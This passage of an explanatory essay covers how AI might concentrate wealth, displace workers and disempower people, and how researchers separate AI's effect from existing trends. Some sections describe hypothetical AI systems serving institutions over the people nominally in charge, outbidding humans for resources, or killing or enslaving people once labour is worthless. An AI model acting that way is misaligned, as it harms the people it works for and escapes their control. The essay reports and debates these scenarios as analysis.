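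Problems in one system then spread to the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence law and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same. Trying to fix a problem in one system may only move it to another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to pay every citizen an income, citizens would depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on their work for its revenue.

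In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the worst outcome, AI-driven industries outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before full automation. Good early wage figures would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it hard to test.

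On this view, the concentration of wealth, the displacement of workers and social isolation are parts of one process, in which machines become more attractive than people as employees, officials and friends. Displacement concentrates wealth directly, because the money firms stop paying in wages goes to whoever owns the machines. Isolation is less closely connected to the other two. Isolated people might find it harder to organise, but Kulveit and colleagues attribute that difficulty mainly to states using AI to shape opinion and behaviour.

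The argument is about how AI causes these effects, which matters for choosing remedies because redistribution alone would leave people dependent on the state's goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

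### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh also thinks ordinary social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, but in a different way. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but together they may do irreversible damage.

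Her scenario for 2040 combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and rights violations. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Political constraints and corporate resistance to taxation have kept a universal basic income too small to help much. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

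These figures are part of a thought experiment and are not forecasts. In the thought experiment, unemployment and inequality make a shock harder to survive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no shock is necessary, and institutions may look efficient while they gradually stop serving people.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The reply makes a global collapse more believable, but it weakens the case that AI is the distinctive cause, because the pandemic spread through those connections without AI. Olivia Helen S. quotes a related complaint from Narayanan and Kapoor, that the accumulative account still relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors, whereas they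 worry about the current path of capitalism.

### Owners, rulers and resistance

Many critics of gradual disempowerment think humanity as a whole would not lose control, because AI systems have owners. If wages disappeared, the income would go to those owners, who could use the systems to invest it and look after their interests. On this view, a few people would become extraordinarily powerful. Even if the critics are right, AI would still have concentrated wealth by making most people's labour unnecessary.

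Defenders answer that ownership is less secure than it looks. Someone who lives on dividends depends entirely on the state to protect that income, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say over how much. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. These precedents are limited evidence, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were impossible to miss, and in both cases the power passed to other people.

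Critics also ask why the leaders of a few governments and companies would let themselves lose control when they have honest AI advisers to warn them. Defenders say that an AI system built for an institution may serve the institution over the person nominally in charge, and that a leader who holds back may lose to a rival who doesn't. The answer depends largely on how strong that competition is compared with leaders' wish to stay in power, which neither side has measured.

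Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He argues that they describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, so the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it is about to fail. Serious conflict could therefore begin well before AI can replace everyone.

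Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, while states could use AI to predict and suppress protest. This explains how resistance could fail, but not why it would fail everywhere. British workers eventually won the vote and the right to bargain collectively, despite the Luddites' defeat. Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning suggests that they could win those rights because employers and armies needed workers. If so, resistance is most likely to succeed while most people still have jobs and can strike.

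### Unemployment as a lesser danger or the main one

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how much unemployment matters. AISafety.info treats it as a real harm that could bring a brutal transition and social unrest. It hints that extinction is the greater danger when it discusses the automation of most labour "assuming it does not wipe out humanity in the process", but it gives no formal ranking. It suggests that people might then no longer need to work to live, and that windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits, could ease the change. The weakest premise is that abundance would free people from needing work. People with no income cannot buy even cheap goods, so the outcome depends on who shares the gains and whether anyone can make them do it.

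In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that lasting mass unemployment would require far more capable AI than people suppose. If AI replaced America's three million truck drivers, they would find other jobs, as displaced workers have for centuries. He writes that to keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, including caring for people and intricate manual work. AI that versatile would be close to doing everything scientists and engineers do. At that point, he thinks, there are "bigger things to worry about", such as an explosion in productivity or human extinction.

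He even thinks AI might master science before it makes low-skilled workers unemployable, because research needs less dexterity and social contact. Progress so far is consistent with that order. Olivia Helen S. notes that an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Robotics has gained less from recent advances.

Karnofsky's weakest premise, stated in a short parenthesis, is that temporary displacement can be set aside because it is no different from the job losses economies absorb every day. The hand-loom weavers' losses lasted far longer than everyday job losses do. Long before AI can do every job, displacement that economists would call temporary could again outlast the careers of the people it affects.

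Others who worry about catastrophe reverse his ranking and treat unemployment as the root of the danger. They argue that society looks after people with useful skills because it depends on what those people produce. If humans remained useful to advanced AI systems, those systems would have a reason to trade with them, or at worst to enslave them, instead of killing them or letting them starve. Humans lose that protection once their work has no value. Even if AI faithfully pursued human values, people would still have to decide which abilities were worth preserving when none of those abilities earned them a living.

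This argument overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but it depends more on the premise that usefulness keeps people safe. Retired people live well without working, as long as others respect their pensions and property, while enslaved people have been extremely useful to those who abused them. People who are worse than machines at everything could also still trade with them. Because of comparative advantage, both sides can gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively well, although the weaker side may not earn enough to live on. People who owned land could use it to support themselves unless someone took it. If AI systems took it, the loss of the land would be a much bigger problem than the owners' lack of a job.

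## How to separate AI's share of a harm from trends already under way

Both sides of the debate over whether AI repeats history or breaks with it need to know how much of a present harm comes from AI. Nobody can observe a world in which AI had not spread, so researchers have to find a proxy for it.

The simplest method is to compare conditions before and after AI arrived and treat any change as AI's effect. This works when an effect is so large and sudden that nothing else could explain it. In a study of the US labour market, Anthropic gives the example of unemployment in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. It thinks AI's effects may look more like those of the internet or trade with China, which are harder to separate from other changes in the economy.

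When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for eight months, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. In the occupations most exposed to AI, that likelihood began rising in early 2022. A researcher who compared only the start of 2022 with the end of 2023 could attribute the rise to ChatGPT, even though it began before ChatGPT was released.

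### Marginal risk

A general way of asking what a technology adds to an existing harm came out of the debate about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run and alter it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the extra danger of misuse that these models create beyond closed models or older tools such as web search. (Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, also contributed.)

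Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step framework for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst names the threat, describes how much of it exists without open models and how society already defends against it, then looks for evidence of an increase. The analyst then asks how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. An open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia adds little risk. A model adapted to make sexual images of a particular person adds a lot, because it lets people without Photoshop skills do the same harm. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete.

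Under this approach, analysts use the critics' history of looms and televisions to estimate how much of a harm would have happened without AI. They subtract that amount, and the dispute is then about what remains.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the framework for deliberate misuse, and it needs changes to fit slow social harms, which involve no attacker. The first step has to describe how ordinary, lawful uses, such as employers buying software or lonely people talking to chatbots, could lead to harm. The same use may also do good, as when a chatbot comforts someone who then stops calling friends, so the analyst has to estimate the net change.

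Employment and friendship change over years and would have kept changing without AI, so the baseline has to be an estimate of how they would have changed. Testing whether AI helps with a cyberattack is simpler, because researchers can give one group an AI system and another only a search engine, and compare them the same afternoon. The baseline also has to include whatever people would have used instead of AI. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), for example, says researchers should compare AI search with existing web search. For a call centre, the alternative to AI might have been cheaper staff abroad.

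AI developers disagree about whether the baseline should include AI already on the market. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes companies whose policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each new model may then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Similarly, the hundredth companion chatbot may add almost nothing to social isolation, even if all hundred together add a great deal. Measuring the effect of AI as a whole therefore requires a baseline without any AI.

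The increase should also be stated in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Loneliness is common, so even a small percentage increase would affect many people.

### An invented example

Researchers who study jobs often use less affected workers to estimate what would have happened without AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one.

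Suppose employment is indexed to 100 in both the jobs most exposed to AI and less exposed jobs when a new chatbot comes out. Three years later, it is 85 in the most exposed jobs and 96 in the less exposed ones. A before-and-after comparison of the most exposed jobs would attribute the whole 15-point loss to AI. But the less exposed jobs also lost 4 points, perhaps because the whole economy was weak. Subtracting those 4 points leaves a gap of 11 points.

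The 11 points measure AI's effect only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it, so researchers check whether they did in earlier years. Suppose the gap was already widening by 1 point a year because older software was replacing clerks. Three more years of that trend would account for 3 of the 11 points, leaving 8 as the estimate of AI's effect. This assumes the old trend would have continued at the same pace. If it was about to stop anyway, the estimate would be 11 points.

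Even the 8 points may not all be due to AI, because another change could have hit the same jobs. Suppose interest rates rose during those three years, and the employers of exposed workers relied more on borrowed money than other employers. Subtracting the less exposed group doesn't fully remove this effect, because that group felt it less. One remedy is to look only at employers who borrow little. If their gap, after allowing for the old trend, is 5 points, higher interest rates could explain about 3 of the original 8. The other 5 could come from AI or from anything else that especially affected exposed jobs, such as a shift to remote work.

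When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, occupations exposed to AI appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed these occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the apparent effect of AI almost disappeared. But US rates rose only months before ChatGPT's release and then stayed high for some time. This weakens the test, because the effects of rates and AI are hard to separate by date.

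A study of vacancies advertised through Sweden's public employment service, described in ProMarket, found that adverts for occupations highly exposed to AI fell about 12% relative to others after the central bank's first rate rise in April 2022. This fall came before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT doesn't explain it. Higher interest rates don't readily explain it either, because exposed occupations were no more sensitive to them than others. The estimated further fall after ChatGPT's release was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

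### Testing for acceleration

If AI accelerates a harm, an existing trend should become steeper. The 8 points in the invented example don't show whether this happened. They could come from a steeper trend, with the gap widening by about 3.7 points every year, or from a single round of cuts by employers in the first year, after which the gap goes back to widening by 1 point a year.

| Years since the chatbot came out | Gap if only the old trend continues | Gap after a one-time shift | Gap with a steeper slope |
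|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 36.7 |

After three years the two histories give the same gap, but after ten the steeper slope has produced twice as large a gap. To tell them apart, researchers need several measurements both before and after the chatbot's release. They can then fit an equation such as

gap = a + bt + cD + dD(t − T)

where t is time, T is the release date, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The starting level is a, the old slope is b, the one-time shift is c, and the change in slope is d. Acceleration means that d is above zero. In the first history c is 8 and d is 0, while in the second c is 0 and d is about 2.7. If the gap jumped and then widened more slowly than before, AI might only have brought forward losses that were coming anyway.

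Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a test of this kind that compares job postings in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The gap between the two groups opened before 2022, showed no clear extra break afterwards and stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually displacing people in the more exposed occupations, the gap should have kept growing.

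The result can depend on what researchers measure. If a firm cuts its yearly intake of trainees from 100 to 80, its hiring falls once, but its number of young employees keeps falling for several years as earlier, larger intakes grow older or leave. The same decision would appear as a one-time shift in hiring and a steeper slope in employment. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found an immediate and lasting drop in the number of 22- to 24-year-olds hired in the most exposed industries after ChatGPT's release. Their employment then fell by 12% over ten quarters. The hiring rate, which divides hires by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer employees.

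The test also needs a date for AI's arrival. Frank and colleagues think November 2022 is a poor choice, since AI models were improving before then and have improved faster since, and employers may base hiring on what they expect AI to do later. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, suggest that 2026 may be the first year when workplaces used AI widely enough to show its effect on new graduates. Graduates' unemployment rises every summer, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and found no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Researchers can also use the data to estimate when a trend changed, but that doesn't tell them what changed it.

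### What exposure scores measure

All these comparisons depend on sorting jobs by exposure. The most widely used scores come from a 2023 paper by an OpenAI-led team. The team took each occupation's tasks from a US government database and counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues warn in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that these scores are based on American jobs and the AI of early 2023, and that they treat a job as a list of separate tasks. The scores leave out much of the judgement and trust that a job requires.

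Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that three newer AI models applying the same rules agreed on only 57% to 73% of tasks, and that their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The paper proposes a different index, based on which tasks AI could learn through trial and error, and finds that AI models agree much more closely when they apply it. Agreement makes a score repeatable, but it doesn't show that the score predicts who will lose work. Lund and colleagues also report that existing scores correlate only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively, so an occupation that one study treats as exposed may be in another study's comparison group.

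Some researchers score occupations' exposure to AI using records of what people ask chatbots to do. These records reflect real use, but chatbot users aren't typical workers. People in computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and 3.4% of US employment, while food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) reran one employment analysis, changing only the conversation records used to score exposure. With the earliest consumer records, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With the latest ones, the fall was 0.22 points, and with records from Claude's business customers, higher exposure went with a rise in employment. Reweighting the scores to match the workforce shrank the estimates by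 42% to 93%.

### People choose whether to use AI

Researchers can avoid exposure scores by comparing people or firms that use AI with those that don't. But users select themselves. A firm may buy AI because it is growing quickly, or because it is in trouble and wants to cut costs. If lonely people are more likely to seek out companion chatbots, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbots have no effect.

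Comparing changes in outcomes between AI users and non-users, instead of levels, removes differences between the groups that stay constant. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark by linking surveys of chatbot use to official employment records, and estimated effects on earnings and hours very close to zero. The method mattered because, as Frank and colleagues note, Danish users and non-users already earned different wages before ChatGPT existed. The estimates would still be biased if the two groups' earnings or hours would have changed differently without chatbots.

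Random assignment solves the problem that people choose whether to use AI, and researchers have run such trials with chatbots. But nobody can randomly give AI to half a country's employers and keep it from the rest. Studies of employment therefore often rely on scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI. These scores are uncertain, but they don't depend on who chooses to use AI. A paralegal, for example, doesn't choose how well AI can search documents.

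### Effects that reach everyone

Subtracting the change in the less exposed group removes everything that affected both groups, including any effect AI had on both. In the invented example, less exposed jobs lost 4 points. If part of that loss occurred because displaced clerks spent less in shops, AI caused that part too, and the 8-point estimate understates AI's effect. A historian who compared hand-loom weavers with stocking knitters would underestimate the harm from power looms, because former weavers pushed down knitters' pay. Anthropic acknowledges that its method would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if the rise affected all workers in parallel.

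The comparison can also overstate job losses. If both groups start with 100 workers and 4 move from exposed jobs into less exposed ones, the groups end up at 96 and 104. The gap is 8 points, although everyone still has a job.

The concentration of wealth is the hardest case because there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without AI. AI changes wealth largely through profits and stock prices, and investors own stocks across borders, so comparing countries helps little. If AI increases the richest 1%'s share of wealth, it reduces everyone else's share by the same amount, so the other 99% can't serve as a comparison group either.

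The remaining methods are accounting and models. An accountant can divide the growth of the richest households' wealth into savings, rising house prices and rising shares in AI companies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these households gained $10 trillion, of which $3 trillion came from AI companies' shares. The $3 trillion does not measure AI's effect, because without AI, investors would have put some of that money into other companies, which the same households might also own.

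An economic model can take such responses into account. Economists write equations for how firms, workers and investors behave, then solve them for an economy with AI and for one without it. In Althoff and Reichardt's *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2025), for instance, workers change occupations and learn new skills as AI alters their tasks, and wages adjust across the economy. Allen's explanation of Engels' pause also came from a model. The results depend on the assumptions, and for wealth an important one is how readily firms replace labour with capital.

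### A checklist

Five questions help in judging any claim that AI has caused or worsened a harm.

- *Timing.* Did the harm start, or get worse faster, after people began using AI in the relevant way? Anything that happened earlier needs another explanation, unless people were acting on what they expected AI to do.
- *Dose.* Is the harm greater where people use AI more? If it is just as large where hardly anyone uses AI, either the cause lies elsewhere or the effect has spread to everyone.
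- *Comparison group.* Who shows what would have happened without AI, and were they on the same path beforehand?
- *Mechanism.* Can researchers trace the steps from using AI to the harm? If chatbots replace friends, people should spend less time with friends as their chatbot use rises. The mechanism doesn't have to be new.
- *Response to removal.* Does the harm ease when a firm drops the software or a chatbot service closes? If it does, that is good evidence against AI. If it doesn't, AI may still be to blame, because lost skills and friendships don't return automatically. The same question applies to rival causes: US interest rates have fallen from their peak, yet the employment gap among young workers was still widening in mid-2026, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*

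## Wealth: whether AI breaks the tie between capital and wages

The argument about wealth relies heavily on models because there is no group whose wealth is unaffected by AI to use as a comparison. An important number in these models is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms switch between labour and capital when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 6% more, it is about 0.6.

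### How piling up capital raises wages

Rich people tend to save a larger part of their income than poor people, which tends to raise their share of total wealth. Capital's need for workers has limited this effect. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, gives the example of a third hammer, which adds little for someone with two hands. As owners accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less, while each worker has more equipment to use and earns more. Part of the benefit of the owners' saving therefore goes to people who saved nothing.

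Capital owners can even lose as a group. Trammell and Patel imagine a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Each owner gains by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income shrinks, while everyone who drinks water benefits from the lower price.

Whether owners as a group gain or lose depends on σ. Call capital K, labour L, the return on a unit of capital r and the wage w. If σ is constant, capital per worker (K/L) moves in proportion to (w/r) raised to the power σ. Rearranging that gives the ratio between the two kinds of income:

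capital income ÷ labour income = rK ÷ wL = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where c is a constant. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker means a smaller capital share. When σ is exactly 1 the exponent is zero and the shares never change. Above 1, the capital share rises as capital accumulates.

Suppose capital starts with a third of national income, which makes the ratio 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same. If σ is 1.5, the exponent is one third. The cube root of 10 is about 2.15, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to about 1.08, and capital ends up with 52% of income. The same calculation for other values, with the wage and the return on each unit of capital set to 100 at the start, gives:

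| σ | Capital share after the increase | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 213 | 5 |
| 1 | 33% | 215 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 52% | 192 | 41 |
| 3 | 70% | 149 | 69 |

Wages rise in every row. Even when σ is 3 and labour's share of income falls from 67% to 30%, each worker earns about 50% more, because the economy produces more than three times as much. Total income from capital rises almost sevenfold, so inequality grows while workers become better off. A falling labour share therefore doesn't show that anyone's pay has fallen. But the formula leaves out the possibility that new technology takes over tasks people used to do, which could lower pay.

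### Piketty and the past

In their essay, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save more, and they earn higher returns because they can pay for better investment managers. One of his examples was American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010.

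For this to concentrate income without limit, capital's share of income must not fall as capital accumulates. Piketty thought it would rise, which requires σ to be above 1. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past and cite several kinds of evidence. One review collected 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, and its results for the United States consistently imply that capital is a poor substitute for labour. Studies of individual firms and industries find that the return on capital falls quickly as capital becomes more plentiful. Among countries with similarly advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as the formula predicts when σ is below 1.

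The direction of invention also suggests that labour has been the scarce input. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could each do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In practice, they have mostly looked for ways to save labour. And if capital could already have grown productively without more workers, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady.

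Trammell and Patel's other argument, that the capital share has been roughly constant for centuries, is weaker. They give a wide range for developed countries, 20% to 40%, and Britain's share crossed that whole range during Engels' pause. But Allen's explanation of the pause fits their view, since wages recovered once enough capital had accumulated.

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, where both the capital stock and the capital share were unusually low in the mid-twentieth century. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital heavily in those years. They also cite a 2014 reanalysis by Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, allowed for depreciation and changing prices, and found that the stock and the share had moved in opposite directions.

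Nearly all this evidence comes from machines that needed people to run them. It shows that the mechanism worked for those machines, but not whether it will work for machines that run, repair and build one another.

### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics eventually to push σ above 1, which would make Piketty right about the future, but they don't predict when. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and in a note dated 9 January 2026 they add that wages "may even be very high". But they claim that the share of income going to workers would shrink towards zero, because adding robots would no longer make robots much less useful.

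If income came almost entirely from capital, its distribution would follow the distribution of ownership. Trammell and Patel give the US Gini coefficient as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would therefore raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

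But people own different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares are more likely to gain value. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Those figures alone imply a Gini coefficient of 0.9, and the true one must be higher because ownership is also unequal within each group.

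Many households cannot benefit from a higher return on capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 some 42% had no shares. Others can buy shares, but not the ones that grow fastest. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19% in the latest figures Trammell and Patel use, and small investors can rarely buy into these companies directly. One explanation for the growth in private ownership is that more of a company's value now lies in technology and ideas. Outsiders find these hard to assess, so large investors who can afford to investigate will pay more than the public would. Pension savers get some exposure through listed companies such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, and Trammell and Patel accept that AI might make private assets easier to value.

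Unequal returns matter because they compound. If one family's fortune grows by 6% a year and another's by 4%, the ratio between them becomes 2.6 times as large after fifty years. In the past, higher wages and lower returns worked against this, and so did new entrepreneurs, who built fortunes that overtook inherited ones. Under full automation neither check would work in the same way, since the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that somebody already owned. Trammell and Patel estimate that the income Gini coefficient would settle somewhere around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If the rich kept saving more and earning more, it would go on rising. (They conclude that only a heavy progressive tax on capital could prevent this, which other economists dispute.)

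Similar reasoning applies between countries. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because their many workers became much more productive once they had modern equipment. If equipment could run without workers, a large population would stop being an advantage, and each country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of global income.

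The mechanism claimed here is new in that an old safeguard would stop working. The claim holds only if machines become good enough to remove the need for labour, owners keep saving, and governments do little to redistribute.

### Whether capital could take everything

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute capital for labor and raise capital's share of income. But he argues that a rising share need not reach nearly 100%. He thinks Trammell and Patel overlook the possibility that it could rise from its historical 30% or 40% to 60% or 70% and then stop.

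His reason is that people accumulate capital only while it pays. The return has to cover depreciation and also reward savers for waiting, perhaps by 3% to 5% a year. Once another machine would return less than the two combined, accumulation stops and the capital share stops changing.

Suppose, using the earlier formula, that capital initially earns 12% a year before depreciation, investors need 8% to keep accumulating it, and technology stays the same. If σ is 1.5, accumulation stops when capital per worker is about 2.6 times its original level and capital's share of income is 41%. If σ is 3, it stops when capital per worker is almost fifteen times its original level and capital's share is 75%. But when σ is 3, the return never falls below about 7%, however much capital accumulates. If investors needed only 6%, they would therefore never stop accumulating, and capital's share would approach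 100%, leaving labour with almost nothing instead of a quarter of income.

Albrecht thinks AI will raise the return investors require. The rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes last year's machines obsolete, and he considers a 30% annual loss of value plausible for advanced AI hardware. Investors would then need 33% a year to cover that loss and earn 3% for waiting. Capital could grow without limit only if it earned that much forever, however many machines already existed.

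This objection is weaker than the figure suggests, because obsolescence comes from improvement. If next year's server does the same work for 25% less money, this year's server loses about a quarter of its value, but the next dollar an investor spends also buys a third more computing power. As long as progress continues and people still value the extra output, each dollar spent on new machines produces more and more, while the required return stays at 33%. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and the required return falls back towards ordinary wear and tear plus the reward for waiting. Obsolescence can therefore slow accumulation for a long time, but it doesn't by itself set a permanent limit. Albrecht's better point is that customers may pay less and less for each additional chip. People would then spend a growing share of their money on whatever remained scarce, which might include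 human work.

He also describes a second route to a labour share of zero. If capital and labour were perfect substitutes, he writes, labour would become worthless however much capital existed. That doesn't follow. The simplest equation for perfect substitution is

Y = aK + bL

where Y is output, a is what one machine produces and b is what one worker produces. Hiring one more worker adds b to output whether the economy has ten machines or ten billion, so in a competitive market the wage stays at b. Albrecht reasons that firms would switch entirely to robots if a robot were 1% cheaper. They would if wages stayed put, but a worker who accepted 1% less would be worth hiring again.

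Labour's share, bL ÷ (aK + bL), shrinks only as machines multiply or improve. If capital's share again starts at one third, a tenfold increase in capital raises that share to 83% but leaves the wage unchanged. Workers keep what they had but, unlike in the table, gain nothing from accumulation. The wage, b, could still be too low to live on, and moving from today's economy to this one could itself cut the pay of people whose skills had been scarce.

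Wages could also fall if people and machines competed for a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Each additional machine would leave less land per worker, so each extra worker would add less output. This is the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Trammell and Patel expect such limits to be far off, since natural resources still account for so little of global income.

### Labour's share since 2000

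This theory does not establish that AI has already moved income from labour to capital. The labour share of US business income was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That was the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that output per hour rose in the same quarter, so workers received a smaller share of a larger hourly output.

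Workers' share of income looks even worse by a different measure. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production across the economy, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year follows the same pattern, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. This percentage isn't comparable with the earlier one, which covers only businesses outside farming.

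The timing is evidence against AI as the main cause, because much of the fall took place more than a decade before ChatGPT. The business measure stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54% and 57%, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The latest figure is only 1.2 percentage points below that range.

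The decline could still have accelerated recently. The share fell by almost a full percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026, and Phillips's report describes workers' bargaining position as much worse than five years ago. But one quarter doesn't establish a trend, and the five-year comparison starts before generative AI was widely used. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprisingly strong recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

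If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) has been below 1, as most estimates imply, accumulating capital should have raised the labour share of income, so something else must have lowered it. One candidate is the computers and robots that took over routine work.

Labour's share of income can also fall when dominant firms grow. Suppose an economy has two firms of equal size, one paying 70% of the value it adds in wages and the other paying 40%. Labour's share is 55%. If the second firm grows until it produces 70% of the total value added, labour's share falls to 49%, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays in wages or replaced any workers with machines. Firms that earn more from software and brands than from employing people can have this effect by winning customers.

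AI could increase the dominance of leading companies. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) noted that AI development rewards size, because more data and computing power produce better models. Size has long been an advantage in computing, but Barr thinks AI may give the leaders an unprecedented one, because companies can use their best models to develop the next ones. On that account, AI would strengthen an existing cause of inequality, partly in a new way. Barr also describes another possible future, in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity and the gains go to the people and small firms that use it. Railways are an encouraging precedent. Trammell and Patel point out that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods they carried.

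Measured shares can also overstate how much owners gain. Both US measures count income before depreciation, and AI equipment loses value quickly. If servers cost $100, earn $40 a year and lose $30 in value, their owner gains $10. The owner of a $100 building that earns $12 and loses $2 also gains $10, but the servers add over three times as much to recorded capital income. As companies replace long-lasting buildings with short-lived computers, some of the income recorded as shifting from labour to capital will go towards replacing the computers.

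### The AI boom as a rival for investment

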